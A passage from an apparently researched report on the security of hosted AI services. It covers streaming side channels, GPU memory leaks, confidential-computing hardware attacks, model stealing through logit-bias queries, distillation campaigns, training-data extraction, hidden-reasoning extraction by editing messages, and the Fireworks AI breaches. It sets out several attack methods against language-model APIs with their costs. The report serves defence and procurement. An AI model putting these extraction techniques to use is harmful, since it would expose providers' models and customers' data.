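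Grouping worked much better for most of the other models they tried. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft did so by adding random text. Several other providers declined to act or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think the leak that remains after adding random text is probably too small to exploit with current methods, though their employer had just adopted that fix.

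*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that a defence has to change the whole pattern of traffic, because classifiers combine sizes, timing, bursts and the progress of the answer. Rewording prompts, for example, reduced the accuracy of identifying which model was in use from 93.2% to 69.5%.

The provider has to build padding and grouping into its service, but the customer can turn off streaming wherever nobody is watching the answer appear. For example, a hospital that transcribes notes overnight loses nothing by receiving each result in one piece, and an observer then sees only the result's total size and how long it took.

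### Data and faults in accelerator memory

Accelerators can also leak data directly. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not NVIDIA. The affected processors didn't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes for each query to a language model, enough to reconstruct the answer.

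To exploit the flaw, the attacker had to run code on the same processor as the victim. The flaw is therefore irrelevant to a service where customers only send prompts, but serious for one where they take turns running their own programs. The provider should clear all accelerator memory before giving a processor to another customer, and test this by writing a known pattern to memory as one customer and checking whether the next can read it.

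Clearing memory doesn't stop an attacker from changing it while the victim is using it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on an NVIDIA processor, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The flipped bits damaged a model's weights and lowered its accuracy by up to 80%. The victim might never suspect an attack, because the damaged model would just look like a bad one.

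*GPUThor* (2026) describes two later attacks that went further. GPUBreach altered the tables that a processor uses to locate memory and gained control of the whole system, and GDDRHammer flipped 34 times as many bits as *GPUHammer*. After the *GPUHammer* attack, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits but can slow inference on the attacked card by up to about 10%. *GPUThor* uses less regular memory access patterns to attack processors with this protection switched on, so error correction alone is no longer enough.

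Most of the largest accelerators use a type of memory other than GDDR6, and results for GDDR6 don't show how vulnerable that memory is. Giving each customer a whole processor, as already recommended for customers who bring their own code, keeps other customers' programs off the same memory. But the customer then pays for idle time, so one who keeps a dedicated processor busy a third of the time pays about three times as much per request as on a fully used one.

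### Confidential computing and its limits

All the defences so far require the customer to trust the provider. Confidential computing is meant to reduce how much trust is needed. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so administrators of the host can't read it. Data also travels encrypted between the main processor and the accelerator. The customer first asks for a remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software running. This is unrelated to an auditor's attestation. The customer sends the prompt only if the software identified matches the expected version.

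The slowdown can be small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with and without protection. Throughput fell by about 1% to 3% with a well-configured system, but by 30% to 40% with standard inference software. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, so the lower figure is best read as what careful tuning can achieve. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found that transferring data between the main processor and the accelerator was an important source of delay. Services that frequently swap models in and out of memory are therefore likely to slow down more.

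In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat the hardware with cheap equipment. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all use a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50. TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and worked on the newer DDR5 memory in current servers.

TEE.fail matters most for AI services. The memory encryption in these processors always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. The researchers watched for repeats to recover the secret keys that sign attestations on Intel machines. They could then forge attestations, including ones that made a workload appear to be running under NVIDIA's confidential computing when it had no such protection. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys used by software inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation keys,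 which a separate secure processor holds. Intel and AMD say these products are not designed to stop physical attacks.

An attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the technology still protects against remote intruders and administrators who never enter the data centre. It protects much less against the provider itself or anyone who handles its hardware. A customer should ask where the machines are and who can open them, and should reject attestations from machines whose location the provider can't establish.

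Confidential computing also doesn't stop the earlier leaks. An inference server inside a protected virtual machine can still share its prompt cache among customers, and the packet sizes of its streamed answers don't change.

### How far a client-separation requirement reaches

General requirements to separate customers, such as the client-separation criterion in C5:2026, cover some of these leaks better than others. An auditor would normally check that one customer can't open another's files, containers or network connections. A shared prompt cache passes that check because the attacker infers something about the victim's data from a response time, without opening the data.

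SP 800-53 is more explicit. Its control SC-4, on information in shared resources, requires a provider to prevent data left in accelerator memory from reaching the next customer, but its explanatory text excludes timing channels. The gap analysis also listed cached prompts under SC-4, which covers their contents but not what their timing reveals. The closest control for timing is SC-31, on covert channels, and the closest for packet sizes is SC-8(4), on concealing communication patterns. Neither is in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, so a provider can implement any of those baselines in full without considering timing or packet-size leaks.

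Gateways leave another gap, because even a provider that separates its customers perfectly treats a gateway as one customer, however many companies use it. The gateway's operator has to accept the same separation requirement for its own customers and test it with two of its own accounts.

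## Limiting the copying of models through their own interface

A paying customer can copy part of the model, or make a rough copy of it, by sending requests and saving the answers, even if the platform separates customers from each other.

An attacker can copy a model in three ways. The first is to steal the weights from storage, which gives an exact copy, and the usual controls on files and administrators apply. The other two require only an API key. The attacker can calculate a few of the weights from numbers the API returns, or can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The imitation shares no weights with the original and may be good only at the tasks the attacker chose, but competitors have reportedly used distillation on a large scale.

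### How a model's scores reveal its size

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that these scores give away part of the model. The model's last step is a multiplication:

z = W · g

Here *g* is the hidden vector, a list of *h* numbers the model computes from the prompt. *W* is a fixed matrix of weights with one row for each token and *h* columns, and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In the open LLaMA models, for example, it had 32,000 tokens, while *h* was between 4,096 and 8,192. The scores are a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of *W*, whatever the prompt.

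Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 0 |

The attacker sees only the last column. C's scores are twice A's plus B's, and the scores for any other prompt would also be a mixture of A's and B's. The attacker concludes that *h* is 2.

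With thousands of prompts, the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. For the scores above, the strengths are about 13.7, 2.7 and 0. Real servers round their numbers, so the surplus strengths are tiny instead of zero. The attacker therefore looks for the largest proportional drop between consecutive strengths. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with an *h* of 2,048, this method gave an estimate of 2,047.

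The scores also reveal *W* in scrambled form. A's and B's scores, written side by side, equal *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the two secret hidden vectors. The attacker can't fully undo the scrambling, because a model with a scrambled *W* and hidden vectors altered to match would give the same answers.

### What the attack cost and how providers responded

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker adds the same large bias, *B*, to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token that would normally win, the reference. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so that amount cancels out when the attacker compares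 two tokens:

token's score − reference's score = token's log-probability − reference's log-probability − B

If *B* is 100 and the API returns −1.2 for the token and −97.9 for the reference, the token's score is 3.3 below the reference's. Each query gives four scores. To find *h*, the attacker needs slightly more than *h* prompts and about as many scores for each, which takes roughly *h*²/4 queries, or about a million if *h* is 2,048.

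With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models that were in service in January 2024:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost to find the size | Cost to recover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

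OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same flaw in 2024 and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, so withholding that size didn't keep it secret for long.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Carlini and colleagues' figures, forbidding customers to use the bias and see log-probabilities in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities altogether doesn't stop the attack either, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token. This takes about 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are visible.

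Removing the bias stops every version of the attack in the study, though other settings might leak scores too. But honest customers also use the bias, for example to force answers into a fixed format. Offering a list of forbidden tokens instead preserves some of these uses. The provider has to make this choice, and a customer whose software depends on scores should check that they will remain available.

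The stolen layer has little practical value by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers behind it, and the campaigns that providers reported in 2026 targeted models' answers and reasoning instead.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation is also a normal way to build a small model from a large one. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, such as a developer shrinking its own model, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the provider's terms. An attacker can save the stronger model's answers as training examples for a weaker one, or have the stronger model clean other data or grade the weaker model's attempts.

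In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Two sets of figures about Alibaba followed, the first reported in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and the second in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
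|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (see above) |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | (see above) |
| Alibaba, first figures | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba, second figures | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

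According to Anthropic, the first three companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Stolen keys also provide such access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Other providers report similar campaigns. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites one that sent Google's models over 100,000 prompts to extract their reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another that began in early July. Its operators manipulated exchanges with the model to obtain reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

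Some of the traffic is harder to recognise because it consists of real users' questions. WDEZ, a local news outlet, reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations, some of them sensitive, to Claude and training on its responses. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that distillers buy other people's conversations with a model, which is hard for a provider to stop.

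### What the victims' figures can show

A provider can count requests and accounts accurately from its own logs, but identifying who was behind them takes more inference. Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

The two sets of Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, but the first works out at about 1,150 exchanges per account and the second at about 43,000. Alibaba may have switched to fewer, busier accounts, or the two sets may count accounts differently. The 3,500 accounts may be only those active on the busiest day, when traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges.

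In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations against the four companies, also accused StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the dates or the list of models is wrong.

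The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the copier benefits. The agencies note that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code for everyday programming, and a provider may not be able to separate such use from the collection of training data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, writing in Interconnects, called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but warned that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse.

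According to CNAS, nobody can directly measure how much distillation helps, because that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and analysts don't have access to the data or the base model. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would hardly spend this much on something useless. That is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies accused in February and still makes some of China's strongest models.

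Anthropic also uses its reports to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in concluding that its rivals depend on copying. The totals can still serve as rough minimums for the suspicious traffic Anthropic noticed, but they don't show what share of a rival's ability came from Claude.

### Recovering customers' records from a fine-tuned model

A customer who fine-tunes a model has a different problem, because the model may repeat its training data to anyone who can query it. If the customer in the earlier example trains a model on ten thousand support conversations and puts it on a public website, any visitor could try to extract those conversations.

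In a training-data extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the model complete or recite stored text. In the best-known demonstration on a hosted service, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2023 to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and printed passages from its training data. About $200 of queries yielded over 10,000 distinct passages. ChatGPT rarely did this in normal use, so finding no recited text in ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing. The experiment extracted pretraining data, most of which is used only a few times during training. Fine-tuning often goes through a small file several times, and this repetition makes memorisation more likely.

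Membership inference reveals less, but it can still do harm. If a model was trained on a debt-advice service's conversations, anyone who can show that a person's message was in the training data learns that the person asked for debt advice. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in 2024 that such attacks barely beat guessing on the pretraining data of large language models. Fine-tuned models are more exposed. In the same year, Fu, Wang and colleagues reported an AUC of about 0.9 for their attack on these models, compared with about 0.7 for earlier attacks. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training record above a random outside one, so guessing gets 0.5.

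Fu, Wang and colleagues attacked open models that they had fine-tuned themselves, and their attack used the models' probabilities. A hosted service that returns only text gives an attacker less information, so their result doesn't directly establish a risk for commercial services. Even an attack with a high AUC can raise many false alarms. For example, an attack with an AUC of 0.9 might typically recognise 82% of training records and wrongly flag 18% of others. If 10,000 of a million candidate messages were in the training data, it would flag 8,200 of them along with about 178,000 messages that weren't. The attack is much more dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular person's data was used in training.

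Differential privacy limits both attacks. During training, the provider caps how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. The guarantee compares two datasets that differ in a single record. For any possible set of results,

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

where *δ* is a very small number and a lower *ε* means more privacy. Yu, Naik and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a language-understanding task. With *ε* at 6.7, a fine-tuned model was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% without the protection. The loss of accuracy is modest, but so is the formal guarantee, since e^6.7 is about 800. In practice the protection is often better than the formula promises. A person who appears in twenty conversations gets less of it, because the usual guarantee covers one conversation at a time.

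The provider has to build differential privacy into its training service, because the customer can't add it afterwards. The customer can take simpler steps on its own, such as deleting names and account numbers, removing duplicate conversations, and planting a few records with invented order numbers before training. If testers can later extract an invented order number from the finished model, real ones are probably at risk too.

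### Protecting the model's reasoning

Providers have put most of their recent effort against distillation into hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tested how much this reasoning helps a copier. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Showing only summaries therefore reduces what a copier gains, but a copier can still learn a good deal from them.

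The providers' autumn reports suggest that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, though Sokhansanj had seen no evidence of this in July. Claude's API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's program sends back with the next message so that the model can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer could edit the messages before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the block's contents. The API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged. If it isn't, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, drops the block.

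The check applies to every API account on Claude's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four slightly older models. Honest developers also edit earlier messages, often to shorten a long conversation, so they have to adapt their software or pay for extra tokens when the model repeats lost reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that its new methods together cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic calls it early evidence. The company can only count extraction it recognises, so a new technique that went undetected would make the reduction look larger than it was. The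 measure also excludes ordinary answers, which distillers can still buy.

OpenAI has made a similar change, described in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the success rate of extraction attempts in OpenAI's internal test fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because they often give the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. This is a real drawback, and customers who run agents on important tasks should keep their own record of every action the agents take.

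### Limits, identity checks and detection across accounts

Limits on each account do little against a network of accounts. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each. A programmer with a busy coding agent can exceed that, so a limit strict enough to stop those campaigns would restrict honest customers first. Tightening limits for accounts that misbehave makes more sense. 许 reports that Anthropic does this for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and has charged for blocked requests since 24 September.

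Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that the company can charge legitimate customers for blocked requests that the model never answered. At the maximum rate, a customer who sends a million requests a day would have about a thousand wrongly blocked.

Identity checks make each new account harder to obtain. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. Honest students and young companies now have to prove who they are before getting access. Anthropic hasn't published a separate figure for how well the checks work. The checks also can't stop a reseller that has already passed them.

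Detection across accounts is more promising because a campaign has to coordinate its accounts. Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing in DeepSeek's traffic. According to 许, it has since banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. The number of bans is weak evidence, since resellers replace accounts. But Anthropic says it gave up revenue on trillions of tokens, which suggests that it turned away a lot of traffic.

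This kind of detection requires examining how customers use the service, and sometimes what they write, which conflicts with promises made to honest customers. CNAS gives the example of Amazon, which guarantees customers of its hosted models that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers. A developer may therefore see little of a campaign that runs through Amazon's cloud. Public gateways make detection harder still because they send many customers' requests under the gateway's credentials. The agencies want providers, clouds and gateways to share information. They could exchange suspected fraudsters' payment details and network addresses without sharing prompts, though even this requires care with honest customers' data.

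### Altered answers and watermarks

The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. They give no measurements of how well this works, and they report that distillers already test the quality of the answers they receive. This is the most worrying of these defences for honest customers, because a wrongly suspected hospital or bank would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a blocked request produces an error. Providers should block or limit suspicious accounts openly, and customers should ask whether their provider ever alters answers instead.

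A watermark has a milder effect. The provider slightly favours certain word choices in a pattern only it can recognise. Readers usually don't notice, and when Google tested its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users' ratings didn't change significantly. A model trained on watermarked text can pick up the pattern. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a test could detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

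A watermark may help to prove copying afterwards, but it can't prevent it. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that distillers can remove an inherited watermark, either by rewording the training text beforehand or by correcting the copied model's word choices after training.

### Why cloud catalogues lack these controls

General cloud control catalogues are designed for attackers who get in without permission and for authorised users who reach more than they should. Someone who distils a model through a paid account does neither, because the account is allowed to query the model and no single answer is secret. Sokhansanj makes a similar point about the law, where the clearest offence is using a false identity or evading a ban rather than collecting the answers.

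The catalogues contain some of the components, such as quotas, differential privacy and AIC4's robustness criteria. But a quota meant to keep a service available can be far too high to stop copying, so an auditor can't tell from its presence whether the service is protected against distillation.

The right setting also depends on the model, so a general rule is hard to write. For instance, a provider could cap the number of biased queries for each prompt to stop the attack on the last layer. Carlini and colleagues warn that the cap must not depend on the hidden size, or it would reveal the number it is meant to protect.

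## Contracting with an AI service provider and its subcontractors

Limits on copying mainly protect the provider's model, but a customer worries more about its own data, which sits on machines where it can't install controls or read the logs. The customer has to secure most of its protection before the first request, through the contract and its choice of what to send. It usually has no contract with the provider's subcontractors.

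### The outsourcing rules

BSI's IT-Grundschutz has three modules on outsourcing. OPS.2.2 is for customers of cloud services, OPS.2.3 for customers of outsourcing in general, and OPS.3.2 for the provider. OPS.2.3 and OPS.3.2 replaced older modules in the 2023 edition. BSI planned to begin replacing the whole collection in 2026 with Grundschutz++, a machine-readable successor, and to let the two overlap for several years. An organisation that wants a certificate should ask its auditor whether IT-Grundschutz or Grundschutz++ applies.

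The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Articles 28 to 30 govern how these firms deal with their technology suppliers. The articles bind the financial firm, so an AI provider mostly encounters these rules as demands in a customer's draft contract.

| Step | BSI modules | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what may leave | A cloud strategy, a definition of each service, a requirements profile for each process | Art. 28(4): does the service support a critical or important function? |
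| Examine the provider | Suitability criteria, careful selection | Art. 28(4)–(5): due diligence and security standards; Art. 29: dependence and subcontractor chains |
| Fix the contract | Security terms and separation of tenants; the provider passes the terms on to its subcontractors | Art. 30: a list of mandatory terms, longer for critical functions |
| Limit what the provider can reach | Rules for connecting the two networks | Only general terms on protecting data |
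| Supervise | A register of outsourced processes, regular reviews | Art. 28(3): a register; Art. 30(3): rights to monitor, inspect and audit |
| Prepare the exit | Rules for planned and unplanned endings; portability for high protection needs | Art. 28(8): documented and tested exit plans for critical functions |

DORA's three articles on suppliers give the least detail on limiting what the provider can access. The general duty to restrict access is in Article 9, which a procurement lawyer may not read. The Fireworks breaches depended largely on what the provider could access.

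Supervisors provide more detailed guidance. The European Central Bank published a guide to outsourcing cloud services in July 2025, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a supervisory statement on outsourcing, SS2/21. Neither document is specific to AI. Like BaFin, both supervisors expect a bank to fit an AI service into its existing framework.

### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

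Fireworks AI runs and fine-tunes open-weight models for other companies. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). It was one of the platforms breached in the October wave of attacks, and intruders got in twice.

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder reached environment variables, including API keys and tokens, that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which run a model against a set of test questions (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). When Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or inference traffic (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

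The second intrusion came through a supplier. On 23 October someone attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder used that company's systems to reach the machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put the total at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

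Fireworks reported on 9 November that the first intrusion had also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. It blames a financially motivated group that resells stolen model access, but has not explained how the intruder got the first credential.

Three well-known customers then reported damage of their own.

**Uber.** On 7 October, the day after Fireworks noticed the misuse, someone used a service provider's credentials to read Uber's data. Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, lists the exposed data as images of driving licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The files were in cloud storage that Uber had built for this provider's work. Uber's cloud security team monitored it but got no alert because the intruder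 logged in with valid credentials.

The provider told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connections. By 13 October, Uber had found that the intruder had read personal data. The letters to the people affected are dated 10 November, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). The national total of 149,346 people comes from a Texas filing, which Lazzaroni (2026) dates to 13 November in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*.

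Uber's letters don't name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. Delgado wrote that Uber had not confirmed this, while Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* states that Uber had. The dates closely match the first intrusion at Fireworks.

**Cursor**, which makes a code editor with AI agents, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage bucket of agent traces (records of what the coding agents read and did). Most of the traces dated from 2025, but some still contained API credentials. The intruder used these to enter other Cursor systems, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026).

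On 29 October the intruder replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The altered version tried to install a lasting back door on users' computers. It was available for about eleven hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. On most computers the remote login would have failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. Cursor first named Fireworks in a report of 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

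Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to classify its customers' AI chats for a feature called Insights and to run open-weight models. Notion (2026) gives this sequence of events. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which included Notion AI chat transcripts. Notion wrote to the affected customers on 9 November. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

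No public source confirms that a single intrusion caused all three cases. David notes that they happened after the first Fireworks incident and that each company points to Fireworks, but that could also be true if there were two or more intrusions.

### Controls that would have limited each effect

| Effect | Term in the contract | Technical control |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of API keys from evaluation jobs | Notice within 24 hours, so that customers can cancel the keys | Short-lived keys with spending caps |
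| Access to Uber's licence images | Suspension of the provider's credentials at the first sign of misuse | Temporary access to one batch at a time, prompt deletion |
| Access to Cursor's old traces | A fixed deletion date | Removal of credentials before sharing |
| Cursor's tampered extension | None with Fireworks would have helped | A check of the publisher's signature on the user's computer |
| Exposure of Notion's transcripts | Retention terms for each product Notion used | Deletion after each job, masking of names and passwords |
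| Exposure of datasets and incomplete models | A ban on customer data on development machines, or within their reach | Separate encryption keys for each customer |

In Uber's case, a deadline for notice might not have been enough. Fireworks detected the misuse on 6 October, so a 24-hour deadline would have expired on 7 October, the day of the access. Under the faster term in the table, a provider that finds someone misusing its internal credentials immediately disables every credential it holds for customers' systems, without waiting to learn which ones the intruder has copied. This interrupts the service, so the customer has to agree to it beforehand.

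Faster deletion would have reduced the damage even if every other control had failed. Nobody has published how long Uber kept the images. If the 149,346 licences had arrived evenly over a year, at about 410 a day, deleting each image after seven days would have left the intruder about 2,900.

### What a no-retention promise covers

Notion believed that Fireworks would keep no data. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had assured Notion of this by contract, but quotes Notion's help page: "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used."

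Fireworks didn't mention Notion in its 9 November update. It said that three products (Inference, Training SDK and Nexus) keep no data by default, and that it had found no impact on any of them.

Both accounts could be accurate. Notion calls its Insights work "classification jobs". If these ran as batch inference, in which a customer uploads a file of requests and collects the answers later, the product has to store data to work. Fireworks suspended self-service upload and download of batch inference datasets after the breach, so such files evidently existed. In that case, Notion relied on a promise that applied to a different, related product. It's also possible that the promise covered Notion's endpoints and Fireworks broke it. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

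Notion's own zero-data-retention promise to enterprise customers also had a gap. KIberblick points out that it covers only requests to model providers, not features such as chat history and Insights, for which Notion has to store the chats itself. An enterprise customer who read only the words "zero data retention" would have missed that Notion stores these chats.

Zero data retention is still worth having. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats and API data that it would normally have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order applied until late September. Unlike a promise to delete data after 30 days, zero data retention protected customers from the order, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

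A customer should ask the provider to list its data-handling commitments for every product and endpoint in use. The list should say what happens to inputs, outputs, uploaded files, cached prompts and error logs. It should also cover requests that an abuse filter flags, since many providers keep those for longer and let staff read them. If a commitment applies only "by default", the contract should name who may change the setting.

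### Deciding what may leave the organisation

Under OPS.2.3, the customer describes each process before outsourcing it, and under SS2/21, banks are expected to classify their data by sensitivity. This is fairly simple for an ordinary cloud service. For example, a customer signing a contract for a payroll system knows that it will receive names, salaries and bank details.

People can type anything into a chat box, and Notion had to advise affected customers to replace any passwords and API keys they had pasted into Notion AI. The classification of chat data therefore has to reflect the most sensitive material staff are likely to paste, unless a filter removes it first. Agent traces are a greater risk because the agent reads files that nobody chose to send.

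DORA's main test is poorly suited to judging the harm from a data leak. Article 30(3) sets stricter contract terms for services that support critical or important functions. Whether a function qualifies depends on how much its failure would harm the firm's finances, services or compliance. A tool that reads identity documents for a minor product might not meet that test, yet still hold copies of 150,000 passports. A bank should separately assess how much harm a leak would do, and demand the stricter terms if either a failure or a leak would be serious.

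The next question is whether the provider needs the data in that form. A model that extracts the text from a licence needs the image, but only for a few seconds. A model that classifies chats by topic doesn't need names. Cursor's traces would have been almost as useful for training with the credentials blanked out, and the intruder would then have found it much harder to get further.

### Examining the provider

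Article 28 requires due diligence before signing. For an AI service, the customer should at least find out the following:

- Which of the provider's systems store or can reach customer data. The list has to include development and research machines, where the second Fireworks intrusion took place.
- Which firms host those systems, and who hosts the provider's backups.
- Which credentials the provider will hold for the customer's own systems, and where it keeps them.
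- How the provider reported its last incident. A first bulletin that later turns out to be too optimistic is normal. The gap between the first warning and the full account is more informative, and at Fireworks it was a month.

A provider's size and funding are weak evidence of its security. Investors valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July, three months before the breaches. Audit reports are better evidence, though the auditor may not have examined the relevant machines.

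The customer often learns least about subcontractors. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a provider that handles personal data can use subcontractors only with the customer's authorisation. The customer usually gives a general authorisation and keeps the right to object to changes. DORA has more detailed rules for subcontractors behind critical functions, which the European Commission adopted in 2025. These rules focus on firms that underpin the service the bank receives. A company that hosts the provider's research machines arguably doesn't underpin that service, so even a correct list of subcontractors could omit it. The customer should ask about any firm whose systems hold or could reach its data, whatever the firm's role.

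### Terms that an AI service adds to the contract

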